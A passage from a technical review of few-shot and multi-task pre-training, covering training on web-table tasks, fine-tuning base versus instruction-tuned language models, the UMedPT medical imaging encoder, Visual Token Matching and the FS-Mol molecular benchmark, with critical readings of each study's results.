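*Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* applied MetaICL to tasks made from ordinary web tables. In each task, the model predicts one column of a table from the others, and each row is one example. In a table from Google's help site, the input might be "report spam" and the answer "submit a spam report". After filtering out low-quality tasks, the researchers had 413,299 tasks from 23,744 websites. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on different subsets and measured its in-context accuracy on 52 standard language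 tasks.

| Training data | Mean change (points) | Median change | Tasks improved | Tasks above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 23 of 52 |
| 5,000 random table tasks | +5.6 | +2.8 | 33 of 52 | 23 of 52 |
| 40 curated language datasets | +6.7 | +3.5 | 32 of 52 | 31 of 52 |
| Tables from support.google.com | +7.5 | +3.6 | 37 of 52 | 34 of 52 |

Training on software documentation from a single site gave slightly better results than training on 40 curated datasets, although none of the test tasks concerned software. The 0.8-point margin is weak evidence that the documentation is really better. The site was the best of 20 websites, and the researchers also tried 30 clusters of similar tasks and 20 single-language datasets, all scored on the same 52 tests. The best result from so many attempts is probably partly luck. There is stronger evidence that narrow material on unrelated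 subjects can match the curated mixture, and other sites also did well, including one with video game trivia.

Variety also did not help in several other tests. Using more than 40 table tasks brought no improvement, and using more than 5,000 made results worse. Limiting each website to one task, which makes the collection more varied, made little difference. The researchers also sorted 2,000 tasks by hand into high, medium and low quality, and training on the high-quality tasks was less than one point better than training on the low-quality ones.

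Very different training sets also improved performance on mostly the same test tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. The models seem to have learned a general skill that almost any consistent set of tasks could teach, perhaps treating the examples in the input as a pattern to continue.

Variety may matter more for fine-tuning, where the model needs useful features as well as a tendency to use the examples it is given. In the CrossFit rerun, which fine-tuned BART-Base on the target examples, the table tasks raised the average score by 1.1 points, while the 120 curated tasks raised it by 8.4 points, by the listed scores. The paper reports that the tables recover 46% of the curated gain, but that figure uses the misprinted average. Using the listed scores, the share is about 14%. Source tasks that work well for in-context learning may therefore be poor preparation for fine-tuning.

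### Newer models

Tests on newer open models partly support the 2024 result. Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model often makes it worse, but the pre-trained base model is not always the better starting point. The instruction-tuned versions have usually also had reinforcement learning, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of multi-task training.

Two papers each fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model on the same data. *How2Everything* (2026) used how-to procedures from the web and scored whether a model's instructions avoid critical mistakes. *Shadow-FT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 medical reasoning examples and averaged accuracy over five medical question sets.

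| Model | Data | Base: before → after | Instruction-tuned: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | How-to | 32.0 → 33.1 | 29.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | How-to | 35.5 → 35.2 | 35.3 → 32.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | How-to | 24.9 → 26.1 | 30.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Medical | 29.5 → 30.1 | 32.2 → 31.4 |

Fine-tuning lowered the instruction-tuned model's score in all four cases, and the fine-tuned base model beat the fine-tuned instruction-tuned model in three of them. But for OLMo and Llama, the instruction-tuned model without fine-tuning scored highest. Llama's fine-tuned base model had a lower average than its fine-tuned instruction-tuned model, though it was ahead on three of the five medical sets. The lower average came mainly from one set, where it scored 12.6 against 24.0.

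Wu, Yang and colleagues combine the strengths of the two versions. They fine-tune the base model, subtract its original weights to get the change, and add that change to the instruction-tuned model:

$$W_I^{+}=W_I+\bigl(\text{Tune}(W_B)-W_B\bigr)$$

Transplanting the change is possible because the two versions have nearly the same weights. On the medical data, it raised the instruction-tuned Llama's score from 32.2 to 34.9. With 2,000 general examples, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests from 68.0 to 65.7, while the transplanted change raised it to 69.4. For the largest text-only model tested, with 32 billion parameters, the two methods were only 0.2 points apart.

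Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, found much greater damage. One pass of direct fine-tuning on 2,000 worked maths problems cut the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B from 41.3% to 21.2%. The transplanted change left it at 38.0%, still below the untouched model. Their own version, which gives less weight to words in the training answers to which the instruction-tuned model assigns low probability, reached 42.9%. They sampled answers with high randomness, which they say exaggerates the damage from direct fine-tuning.

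By contrast, *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a model for scientific text and images, found in preliminary runs with a small model that the instruction-tuned version did as well as the base version or slightly better after further training on science data. That training was on a much larger scale than few-shot adaptation. Ruan and colleagues and Wu, Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned on far more than the 40 examples used in the 2024 test, so that test's exact setting remains untested on these models.

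The gain in in-context learning, the other half of the 2024 result, is less reliable on newer models. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 21 language tasks with solved examples in the input, and the base model scored higher in nine pairs. On a test of medical calculations with one solved example, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that the base version scored higher for every model except the smallest Qwen3. T5-Large performed poorly with prompts before instruction tuning, while newer base models already perform well with them, so instruction tuning has less room to improve them.

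İrsoy and colleagues also blended the weights of each pair in steps of one eighth. In all 18 cases, the best in-context score came from a model with less than full-strength instruction tuning. Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 after instruction tuning and 61.9 at the halfway point. They picked the best blend on the same 21 tasks, so the improvement is probably a little overstated. However, the halfway model's win rate against GPT-4 on open-ended questions was 15.8 points lower than the fully instruction-tuned model's.

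## Image encoders trained on many kinds of labels

Text tasks can share one output format, but image labels take different forms. One dataset has a single diagnosis for each X-ray, another has a label for every tumour pixel, and another has a box around each cell. Schäfer, Nicke and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming data scarcity in biomedical imaging with a foundational multi-task model*, trained one encoder on all these kinds of label at once. Their model, UMedPT, learned 17 tasks from public datasets of X-rays, microscope images, and CT and MRI scans. The researchers also included a few large auxiliary datasets, some non-medical, to teach it to handle images in general.

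### How UMedPT combines the tasks

The shared encoder turns an image into feature maps at several resolutions. For classification, a head with a single linear layer takes the average of the coarsest map as input. For segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, a shared decoder merges the maps into one feature vector per pixel, and a one-layer head predicts a class from each vector. For detection, a second shared decoder feeds a head that predicts each object's class and the edges of its box. Only the heads are specific to a single task, so a new segmentation task starts with a trained decoder as well as a trained encoder.

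Training on 17 tasks in a single pass would normally need a great deal of memory. The computer must store the intermediate results for every task until it has worked out the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. Schäfer and colleagues instead process one batch from one task, add its gradient to a running total, discard the intermediate results and move on to the next task:

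$$g=\sum_{t=1}^{17}\nabla_\phi\,\mathcal{L}_t$$

After processing a batch from every task, they update the encoder $\phi$ once, using the total $g$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so this gives the same update as processing all the tasks together. If each batch needs 8 gigabytes for its intermediate results, processing 17 tasks at once takes 136 gigabytes, while processing them in turn takes 8. Adding tasks increases memory use only through their small heads, though each update takes longer. In a smaller experiment, training without this accumulation gave worse results, much as Aghajanyan and colleagues found with text when each step used only one dataset.

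Schäfer and colleagues take one batch from every dataset per update, regardless of the dataset's size, and scale the losses to a common starting size, as Aghajanyan and colleagues did. (The printed formula for UMedPT multiplies the classification loss by the logarithm of the number of classes instead of dividing by it, which would make the starting losses more unequal.) They also dropped batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales features using averages over a batch. It performed poorly, probably because batches of X-rays and stained tissue have very different averages.

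### UMedPT against an ImageNet encoder

The baseline was an encoder pre-trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Schäfer and colleagues adapted both encoders to eight medical datasets, using between 1% and 100% of each training set and five random subsets at each size. They first trained a new head on the frozen encoder, then fine-tuned the whole model. They chose the training settings on artificial pictures of geometric shapes and ran the medical tests once, without validation images. The reported label counts therefore include every medical label used, which is unusual in few-shot work on images.

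The table shows how much training data UMedPT needed, with its encoder frozen, to match the ImageNet encoder trained on all the data. Scores are F1 out of 100, except the nuclei score, which is average precision out of 1.

| Target | ImageNet result to match | Data UMedPT needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue types (related) | 95.2, fine-tuned | 1% |
| Pneumonia in children's X-rays (related) | 90.3, best run | 1% |
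| Finding cell nuclei (related) | 0.71, fine-tuned | 50% |
| Tuberculosis in X-rays | best run | 50% |
| Brain tumours in MRI | 89.0, frozen | 5% |
| Breast cancer, tissue slides | 72.9, frozen | 50% |
| Breast tumours, microscope images | 82.3, frozen | 50% |

The 1% figure holds for the two related classification tasks. For pneumonia, 1% is about 50 X-rays, and with about 250 the frozen UMedPT encoder reached 93.5, its best score on that task. The colon result is much weaker evidence because UMedPT's source data included that dataset's training images. The test images came from other patients, but the task was not new. One per cent of that dataset is also 1,000 images, which is a lot for few-shot learning.

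On the unrelated targets, UMedPT is often compared with a low ImageNet result. On the microscope images of breast tumours, UMedPT needed half the data to match a frozen ImageNet encoder's score of 82.3, but the ImageNet encoder scored 98.4 when fine-tuned on all the data. Fine-tuned UMedPT also scored 98.4. When both encoders were fine-tuned, UMedPT matched ImageNet with half the data or less on only two of the five unrelated datasets. The abstract gives the 50% figure for out-of-domain tasks in general, which hides the difference between the frozen and fine-tuned comparisons.

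Tuberculosis was one of the clearer successes, with fine-tuned UMedPT matching the best ImageNet result using 5% of the data, or about 23 X-rays. The researchers count this task as out-of-domain because no source dataset had tuberculosis labels, although UMedPT had trained on other X-rays. They split the brain and breast-tumour images at random, so images of the same patient may be in both the training and test sets. That would make both encoders score higher than they would on new patients.

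The fifth unrelated task was to outline polyps in photographs from inside the colon. With frozen encoders, the ImageNet encoder beat UMedPT, which is surprising because only UMedPT had been trained on segmentation. With fine-tuning, UMedPT scored higher. The two were almost level with all 700 training images (0.911 for UMedPT and 0.905 for ImageNet, on an overlap measure with a maximum of 1), but with 1% of the images, or seven, UMedPT scored 0.797 and ImageNet 0.683. The standard deviations over the five runs were 0.09 and 0.144, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

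### What the extra kinds of labels contribute

Schäfer and colleagues also trained a version of UMedPT on the classification tasks alone and compared it with the full model on pneumonia, polyps and cell nuclei. They report a great benefit from including segmentation and detection, especially for similar targets. But the classification-only version was trained on fewer datasets as well as fewer kinds of labels, so the benefit may come partly from the extra images.

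Extra tasks can help even when they teach nothing related to the target. In *A Study of Autoregressive Decoders for Multi-Tasking in Computer Vision*, Beyer, Wan and colleagues (2023) froze an image encoder and trained a decoder on top of it to write answers as text. On questions about writing in pictures, the decoder scored 54.8% when trained on that task alone. Adding a large set of pictures labelled with the words visible in them raised the score to 60.5%. Adding pictures with no visible writing instead, labelled with ordinary descriptions, raised it to 59.7%, so almost all of the gain came without practice at reading. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the added tasks mainly reduce overfitting. Their encoder was frozen, though, so the extra tasks could not improve its features, whereas in UMedPT they could.

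Schäfer and colleagues compared multi-task and single-task training more directly on MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 pixels a side. They trained one network on 12 of its datasets together and a separate network on each. On the five datasets of 3D scans, the joint network averaged 86.5% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the separate networks and 83.8% for a published network built for 3D scans. On the seven datasets of flat images, the joint network averaged only 0.6 points higher than the separate ones and did worse on four.

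Part of the 3D gain from joint training arises because some separately trained networks learned very little. On the blood vessel dataset, the separate network scored exactly 88.74% in every run, and so did one with a different architecture. Both were probably predicting the most common class every time. Joint training raised the score to 94.3%, which is useful, but better training settings for the separate network might have done the same. All 12 targets were also source tasks, so this experiment does not test transfer to unseen tasks.

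### Self-supervised medical encoders

In the ImageNet comparison, the subject of the images, the number of tasks and the kinds of labels all differ at once. The comparison also lacks an obvious competitor, an encoder pre-trained on medical images without labels. Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelled pre-training usually did better, but they did not test this themselves.

Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT*, have since compared UMedPT with three self-supervised medical encoders, using scans from four European centres. They trained a simple classifier on each frozen encoder's features to identify patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing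 gives 0.5. UMedPT scored 0.81 and the self-supervised encoders between 0.70 and 0.74. Med3D, another encoder pre-trained with labels, scored lowest at 0.66, so labels alone do not explain UMedPT's lead. The encoders also differ in design and source data, and this was not a few-shot test because it used well over a thousand training patients.

*How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison by holding the architecture fixed. It introduces SuPreM, a model pre-trained on CT scans in which experts had outlined organs and tumours. SuPreM needed 99.6% fewer pre-training scans than a self-supervised model with the same architecture. After fine-tuning, it performed as well with 512 labelled target scans as the self-supervised model did with 1,024. Models pre-trained with labels also generally did better with 5, 10 or 20 target examples. But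 the target tasks again involved outlining organs and tumours, so the source labels were unusually close to the target labels.

Newer self-supervised methods may have removed some of this advantage. *GALA-3D* (2026) reports beating the strongest outside model in its comparison by 2.2 to 3.1 points, using labels for as little as one scan and up to 10% of the data. *Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (2026), which includes SuPreM among its comparisons, also reports better results without expert labels.

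Outside medicine, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, compared four frozen encoders with the same architecture on a very small set of closely similar classes. An encoder trained on class labels had an AUC of 0.768, one trained on pictures with captions had 0.735, and the self-supervised DINOv3 did worse than both. This result covers only one domain, and it conflicts with those of Luo and colleagues, where DINOv2, an earlier model of the same family, did well across ten datasets. The best kind of pre-training seems to depend on the target.

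### Ten labelled images for a new kind of task

None of these comparisons changes the number of source tasks while holding the images fixed. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Universal Few-shot Learning of Dense Prediction Tasks with Visual Token Matching*. Each of their tasks is to predict a property of every pixel in an indoor photograph, such as its distance from the camera or the direction the surface faces. They split ten tasks into five pairs, keeping similar tasks together, and tested the model on each pair after training it on the other eight tasks. This is a strict test of generalisation to unseen tasks, although some source tasks, such as predicting surface curvature, depend on the same 3D shapes as the target tasks.

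For each new task, the model had ten labelled images. Its method, Visual Token Matching, cuts images into patches and builds the answer for a new patch from the labels of similar patches in the support set:

$$g(y^{q}_{j})=\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\sigma\bigl(f(x^{q}_{j}),f(x^{i}_{k})\bigr)\,g(y^{i}_{k})$$

Here $x^q_j$ is patch $j$ of the new image, and $x^i_k$ is patch $k$ of support image $i$ with label $y^i_k$. The image encoder $f$ and the label encoder $g$ turn patches into vectors, and $\sigma$ gives more weight to support patches that resemble the new one. So a patch of distant wall gets a distance close to those of similar wall patches in the ten images. A decoder then turns the predicted vectors back into pixels. To adapt to a task, the researchers adjust only the image encoder's bias terms (constants added inside each layer), which for each output channel make up about 70,000 of the model's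 203 million weights.

The experiment compared four ways of preparing a network before it used the ten images. The table shows results for four of the ten tasks, and its last row is for a standard network trained on all the target labels.

| Preparation | Objects (overlap, higher is better) | Surface direction (error, degrees) | Distance (error) | Texture edges (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.064 | 21.1 | 0.196 | 0.100 |
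| Self-supervised encoder | 0.058 | 15.8 | 0.162 | 0.114 |
| The same, then multi-task training | 0.268 | 13.1 | 0.111 | 0.078 |
| The same, then episodic training with matching | 0.410 | 11.4 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| All target labels | 0.445 | 6.4 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

Self-supervised pre-training helped on five tasks, mostly those that depend on 3D shape, and made no difference to labelling objects. It did worse than random weights on texture edges and one other low-level task. Multi-task training then improved nine of the ten tasks. Replacing plain multi-task training with episodes and matching improved eight tasks and slightly worsened the two low-level ones. On the nine tasks scored by error, the three steps reduced error by an average of about 6%, 21% and 13%, respectively.

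The 21% reduction probably has several causes. The self-supervised network started with an untrained decoder and had to learn from ten images how to produce a full-size output, which the multi-task network had already learned on eight tasks. The multi-task network had also trained on indoor photographs, while the self-supervised encoder had trained on ImageNet. A self-supervised encoder trained on the same indoor photographs would have been a stronger baseline. The last step also combines two changes, episodic training and the matching formula.

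Kim and colleagues also varied the source data for two target tasks. On the same photographs, the object score averaged 0.288 with two source tasks, 0.392 with five and 0.410 with eight. When they kept all eight tasks but only an eighth of the photographs, the score was still 0.398, much better than with two tasks, even though that run used half as many labels in total. Its error on surface direction was also lower, at 12.2 degrees against 17.4. This is direct evidence that the variety of tasks matters apart from the amount of data, but it covers only two targets, and the results with two source tasks depended heavily on which two were used.

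UMedPT's source datasets mostly have one kind of label per image. Kim and colleagues simulated this by labelling each photograph for only one of the eight tasks. The object score was 0.356, compared with 0.398 when the same number of labels fully covered fewer photographs. This drop was smaller than the one caused by removing tasks.

The advantage over ordinary training disappeared with enough target data. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their model on all the target labels, it did slightly worse than the standard network on seven of the ten tasks. They suggest this happened because of negative transfer from the source tasks and because every answer must pass through the matching step.

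### When a frozen encoder beats fine-tuning

In the image experiments, the number of labels alone did not decide whether freezing or fine-tuning worked better.

Freezing worked best for whole-image labels close to the source tasks. UMedPT's best pneumonia score came from a frozen encoder, and on the colon images, fine-tuning lowered its score to about that of the ImageNet encoder. Schäfer and colleagues examined whether such drops came from overfitting or from losing features learned in pre-training, and found that the cause varied between datasets. In a contest to recognise tumours in colon tissue slides, a small network on frozen UMedPT features trained on 499 slides in under ten minutes. It reached an AUC of 99.7% on slides mostly from hospitals outside the training set, and the next entry reached 97.3%.

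General-purpose encoders can show the same effect. In *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026), a classifier on a frozen image encoder beat full fine-tuning by 3 to 8 points with 200 training images of 100 kinds of object. The researchers fixed the fine-tuning settings in advance, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

Freezing also avoids training a large network on a small hospital dataset. In *A pre-trained foundation model framework for multiplanar MRI classification*, Zhang, Mali and colleagues (2026) used scans from 265 patients to predict whether rectal cancer had grown into nearby blood vessels. On one view of the scan, a simple classifier on frozen UMedPT features had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for a conventional network trained on the same scans. The margins of error are wide because there were only 66 test patients, and the researchers did not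 try fine-tuning the UMedPT encoder.

Freezing the encoder works badly when its features lack something the target task needs, as when the target lies outside the subspace in the linear model. On the tuberculosis X-rays, fine-tuned UMedPT needed about 23 images to match the best ImageNet score, and frozen UMedPT needed about 230. On polyps, fine-tuning beat freezing even with seven images. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) used SuPreM to find abnormal kidneys. SuPreM's frozen features gave an AUC of at most 0.605, and fine-tuning the whole encoder gave 0.840.

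Frozen encoders do worst on tasks that need pixel-level answers. Beyer and colleagues found that freezing worked about as well as fine-tuning for classification, captions and questions about images. When the decoder had to outline and name everything in a picture, however, the frozen encoder scored 5.0 out of 100 and the fine-tuned one 32.1. The 2023 preprint of *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Biomedical Imaging with a Foundational Multi-Task Model* (Schäfer, Nicke and colleagues) tested outlining organs in MRI scans. Neither UMedPT, the paper's encoder, nor an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet gave satisfactory results when frozen. Training an encoder to name or describe whole images does little to make it keep exact positions.

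Fine-tuning a large encoder can also make it perform worse than leaving it frozen. *Manekko* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of several 3D medical encoders on segmentation. Most improved with fine-tuning, but 3DINO, a large self-supervised encoder, scored below its frozen version on all six CT datasets, in one case by 39.4 points out of 100.

A developer can also adjust only a small part of the encoder. In Visual Token Matching, leaving out the adjustment of bias terms cut the object score from 0.410 to 0.0002, so adjusting a tiny share of the weights was enough for the model to learn from ten images. Schäfer and colleagues suggest similar partial fine-tuning for encoders like UMedPT but did not test it.

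## Molecules: thousands of small laboratory datasets

UMedPT learned from 17 source tasks, some of them large, while drug chemistry offers thousands, nearly all small. A chemist who wants to block a protein makes a molecule, measures how strongly it acts on the protein in a laboratory test (an assay), alters the molecule and measures again. A typical project can make and test only a few hundred molecules, and early on it may have a few dozen measurements. A model that predicted activity from a molecule's structure would spare the chemist from making many useless molecules. Finished assays on other proteins, available in public databases, could serve as source tasks. In the linear model, source tasks can be small as long as they cover the target's features, because the encoder error depends on the total number of source examples.

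### The FS-Mol benchmark

*FS-Mol* (Stanley, Lanini and colleagues, 2021) turned one such database, ChEMBL, into a benchmark for few-shot learning. It treats each assay with 32 to 5,000 measurements as one task and leaves out larger ones, which are often noisy automated screens. The average task has 94 molecules. The benchmark has 4,938 source tasks, 40 validation tasks for tuning and 157 test tasks, all of which concern enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions).

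The raw measurement is the concentration at which a molecule has half its full effect. These measurements are noisy, so Stanley and colleagues labelled each molecule active or inactive instead. A molecule is active if it is more potent than the median molecule in its assay, or than a fixed cutoff when the median is unusually high or low, so about half the molecules in each task are active. For each test task, they drew random support sets of 16 to 256 molecules, ten per size, and scored the model on the task's other molecules.

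The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), minus what guessing would give:

$$\Delta\text{AUPRC}=\text{AUPRC}-\frac{\text{active query molecules}}{\text{all query molecules}}$$

For example, a query set might have six molecules, three of them active, which the model ranks from most to least promising as active, inactive, active, active, inactive, inactive. At the three active molecules, the share of the list so far that is active is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. The average of these, 0.81, is the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives about 0.5, and subtracting this leaves a score of 0.31. A perfect ranking would score 0.5.

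### Pre-training against a random forest

The benchmark's main comparison is between methods that use the source tasks and methods that use only the support set:

- **Random forest:** a large set of decision trees, trained on the support set. Its main input is a fingerprint, a list of the small substructures a molecule contains. This is the standard tool in industry for datasets this small.
- **Similarity search:** no training at all. It ranks new molecules by how closely their fingerprints match those of the labelled ones.
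- **Graph network from scratch:** a neural network that treats atoms as points and bonds as links, and repeatedly updates each atom's vector from those of its neighbours. It trains on the support set alone.
- **Multi-task graph network:** ten shared layers of the same general kind, trained on all the source tasks with a separate head for each. A new task gets a new head, which the researchers train on the support set.
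- **Prototypical network:** the method from few-shot image classification, with "active" and "inactive" as the two classes. It trains on episodes drawn from the source tasks, and its input includes fingerprints as well as the molecular graph.

A newer method is ADKF-IFT, which Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022) introduced in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*. Its head is a Gaussian process, which predicts a molecule's activity from labelled molecules with similar features and has only a few settings, such as the noise level and how quickly similarity fades with distance. Chen and colleagues fit those settings $\theta$ separately to each task's support set $S_t$, and train the encoder $\phi$ so that the fitted heads predict the query molecules $Q_t$ well:

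$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{query}}\bigl(\phi,\theta_t^*(\phi);Q_t\bigr),\qquad \theta_t^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{support}}(\phi,\theta;S_t)$$

Changing the encoder also changes the best head settings, and the method includes this effect when it computes the encoder's gradient.

*A Strong Baseline for Molecular Few-Shot Learning* (Formont, Jeannin and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores of all these methods. It uses support sets of at most 128 examples because some test tasks are too small for larger ones.

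| Method | Uses labelled source tasks | 16 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network from scratch | no | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Random forest | no | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Similarity search | no | 0.113 | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Multi-task graph network | yes | 0.112 | 0.177 | 0.223 |
| MAML | yes | 0.160 | 0.174 | 0.192 |
| Prototypical network | yes | 0.206 | 0.271 | 0.301 |
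| ADKF-IFT | yes | 0.231 | 0.287 | 0.318 |

With 16 examples, multi-task pre-training scores only 0.019 higher than the random forest, and each score has a standard error of 0.006 or 0.007. It scores 0.091 higher than a graph network trained from scratch, but no higher than similarity search, which chemists can run with an ordinary fingerprint program. A paper that compared it only with the network trained from scratch would report a fivefold improvement.

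The prototypical network and ADKF-IFT make much better use of the source tasks. ADKF-IFT scores higher with 16 labelled molecules than the random forest does with 128, so on this average the source tasks help more than 100 extra measurements would. The random forest narrows the gap with more labelled molecules, and it overtakes MAML by 128 because MAML gains little from extra data.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues had the models predict the potency itself on 111 test tasks. The table shows the average rank among eight methods with 256 examples, where 1 is best.

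| Method | 16 examples | 64 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task graph network | 6.61 | 6.15 | 5.58 |
| Random forest | 5.00 | 4.16 | 3.56 |
| ADKF-IFT | 2.12 | 1.68 | 1.36 |

Here the multi-task graph network ranks behind the random forest at every size, and ADKF-IFT's lead grows with more data.

### A simple classifier on an ordinary encoder

Formont and colleagues suspected that the adaptation step caused the weak multi-task result, which had seemed to show that molecules need meta-learning (practising adaptation to small support sets during pre-training). They pre-trained a multi-task graph network on the FS-Mol source tasks in the ordinary way, froze it and fitted a small classifier to its output vectors.

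Their linear probe learns one direction per class and compares each molecule's vector with it. Their quadratic probe instead measures the distance from a molecule's vector $z$ to the centre $w_k$ of each class, allowing for how widely the class spreads in each direction:

$$(z-w_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-w_k),\qquad \Sigma_k=(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma_{k,\text{support}}+\lambda I$$

$\Sigma_{k,\text{support}}$ is the spread of the class in the support set. Because there are far more features than molecules, some plane almost always separates the two classes perfectly, so gradient descent on $\Sigma_k$ could push the training loss towards zero by stretching the distances without limit. Formont and colleagues avoid this by calculating $\Sigma_k$ directly from the examples and blending it with a neutral spread $I$, with $\lambda=0.2$. They tuned the probes on the 40 validation tasks, so a user needs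 no extra labels for the target.

| Method | 16 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.224 | 0.273 | 0.301 |
| Quadratic probe | 0.227 | 0.279 | 0.310 |
| ADKF-IFT | 0.231 | 0.287 | 0.318 |

The linear probe doubles the score of the earlier multi-task graph network at 16 examples. ADKF-IFT is still ahead at every size, but it leads the quadratic probe by at most 0.008, and each score has a standard error of about 0.01. The prototypical network measures distance to the class centres in a similar way to the quadratic probe but trains on episodes. The quadratic probe scores 0.02 higher than the prototypical network at 16 examples and 0.01 higher at 128. Most of the gain over the random forest therefore comes from the labelled source tasks, and episodic training adds little.

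An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a version of ADKF-IFT without its most elaborate part, which accounts for how the best head settings change with the encoder. The full method was not significantly better than this version at classifying molecules as active or inactive with 32, 64 or 128 examples, but it was better at predicting potency with every number of examples tested.

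The comparison with the earlier multi-task network is harder to interpret because Formont and colleagues changed several things at once. Their encoder takes fingerprints as well as the molecular graph, and their heads are much smaller than those of the earlier network, which had to learn a hidden layer of 512 units for each new task. It is also unclear how much of the network Stanley and colleagues fine-tuned. Formont and colleagues write that it was the whole network, and Chen and colleagues that it was only the task-specific parts. No experiment here separates the effects of these differences.

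Fingerprints probably account for much of the difference. In *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction*, Fifty, Leskovec and Thrun (2023) retrained the main methods with the molecular graph as the only input. With 16 examples, the prototypical network's score fell from 0.206 to 0.185, and ADKF-IFT's fell from 0.231 to 0.093, which matched the random forest. They used the settings that Chen and colleagues had developed for the version with fingerprints, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. Still, the random forest always had fingerprints and the original multi-task network never did, so the benchmark's first comparison gave the two models different information.

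Pre-training without labels from similar assays does much worse. Formont and colleagues fitted linear probes to 14 publicly available molecular encoders, most of them self-supervised. At 16 examples these scored between 0.045 and 0.098. The best encoder, which had trained on many labelled tasks, did about as well as the random forest. None of the 14 had trained on FS-Mol's source tasks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of how close the training data is to the target.

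### Newer methods

Fifty and colleagues also proposed CAMP, which applies in-context learning to molecules. A transformer with 100 million weights receives the labelled molecules, each joined to its label, together with the new molecule, and predicts the missing label. With 16 examples and no fingerprints, it scored 0.229, close to the best methods that use fingerprints. With 128 examples it scored 0.273, below the prototypical network's 0.290 with the same input. CAMP is also fast, which is useful because chemists may want to screen billions of molecules. It took under 4 minutes on a test set of 1,513 molecules, while the prototypical network took almost 17.

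In *UniMatch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compare molecules at several levels, from single atoms to the whole structure, and add meta-learning. They report a 6.52% improvement over earlier methods on FS-Mol. If that is a relative gain on a score of about 0.23, it amounts to 0.015, much less than the gap between any of these methods and the random forest.

Rankings also change between benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested ADKF-IFT on four older collections with 20 labelled molecules per task. Among methods trained from scratch on each collection, it ranked first on three. On the fourth, SIDER, which covers drug side effects, it scored 67.7, while the best of these methods scored 74.7. SIDER is the smallest of the four, with 1,427 compounds and 21 source tasks.

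### Related proteins in the source tasks

FS-Mol's test proteins are unseen in that no source task concerns them, but source tasks may concern their close relatives. Kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, are the subject of 125 of the 157 test tasks and 1,497 of the source tasks. Most drugs that block kinases bind in the same pocket, which is similar across much of the family, so a molecule that blocks one kinase often blocks others.

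Stanley et al. and Chen et al. both report their scores by enzyme class. The table gives one average for the other six classes, weighted by number of tasks.

| Method | Kinases, 16 examples | Other enzymes, 16 examples | Kinases, 64 examples | Other enzymes, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.082 | 0.138 | 0.152 | 0.208 |
| Multi-task graph network | 0.113 | 0.108 | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 0.217 | 0.163 | 0.285 | 0.213 |
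| ADKF-IFT | – | – | 0.299 | 0.233 |

On enzymes other than kinases, the multi-task graph network does worse than the random forest at 16 examples. Its small overall advantage comes entirely from kinases. The better methods also beat the random forest on other enzymes, but by much less. At 64 examples, ADKF-IFT's advantage is 0.147 on kinases and 0.025 on the other enzymes. There are only 32 tasks on those other enzymes and their scores are uncertain, so the smaller gain may not be distinguishable from zero. The benchmark's average mostly measures whether data on many kinases helps with another kinase.

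Of the 27,520 compounds in the test tasks, 43% also appear in the source or validation tasks, with labels for other proteins. A network may therefore learn during pre-training that a compound blocks one kinase, then have to predict whether the same compound blocks another. This is legitimate, because chemists often have such measurements, but it makes the task easier than predicting the effects of an entirely new compound. The support and query molecules also come from a random split, so they often share a core structure. Stanley and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that real projects test variations on known molecules.

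CLAMP is an encoder that learns from written descriptions of assays. According to Formont and colleagues, its pre-training data included every test task's support set, so the tasks were not unseen. They retested CLAMP with those sets removed from the pre-training data and got 0.202 at 16 examples, similar to the published score.

### Transfer among 244 kinases

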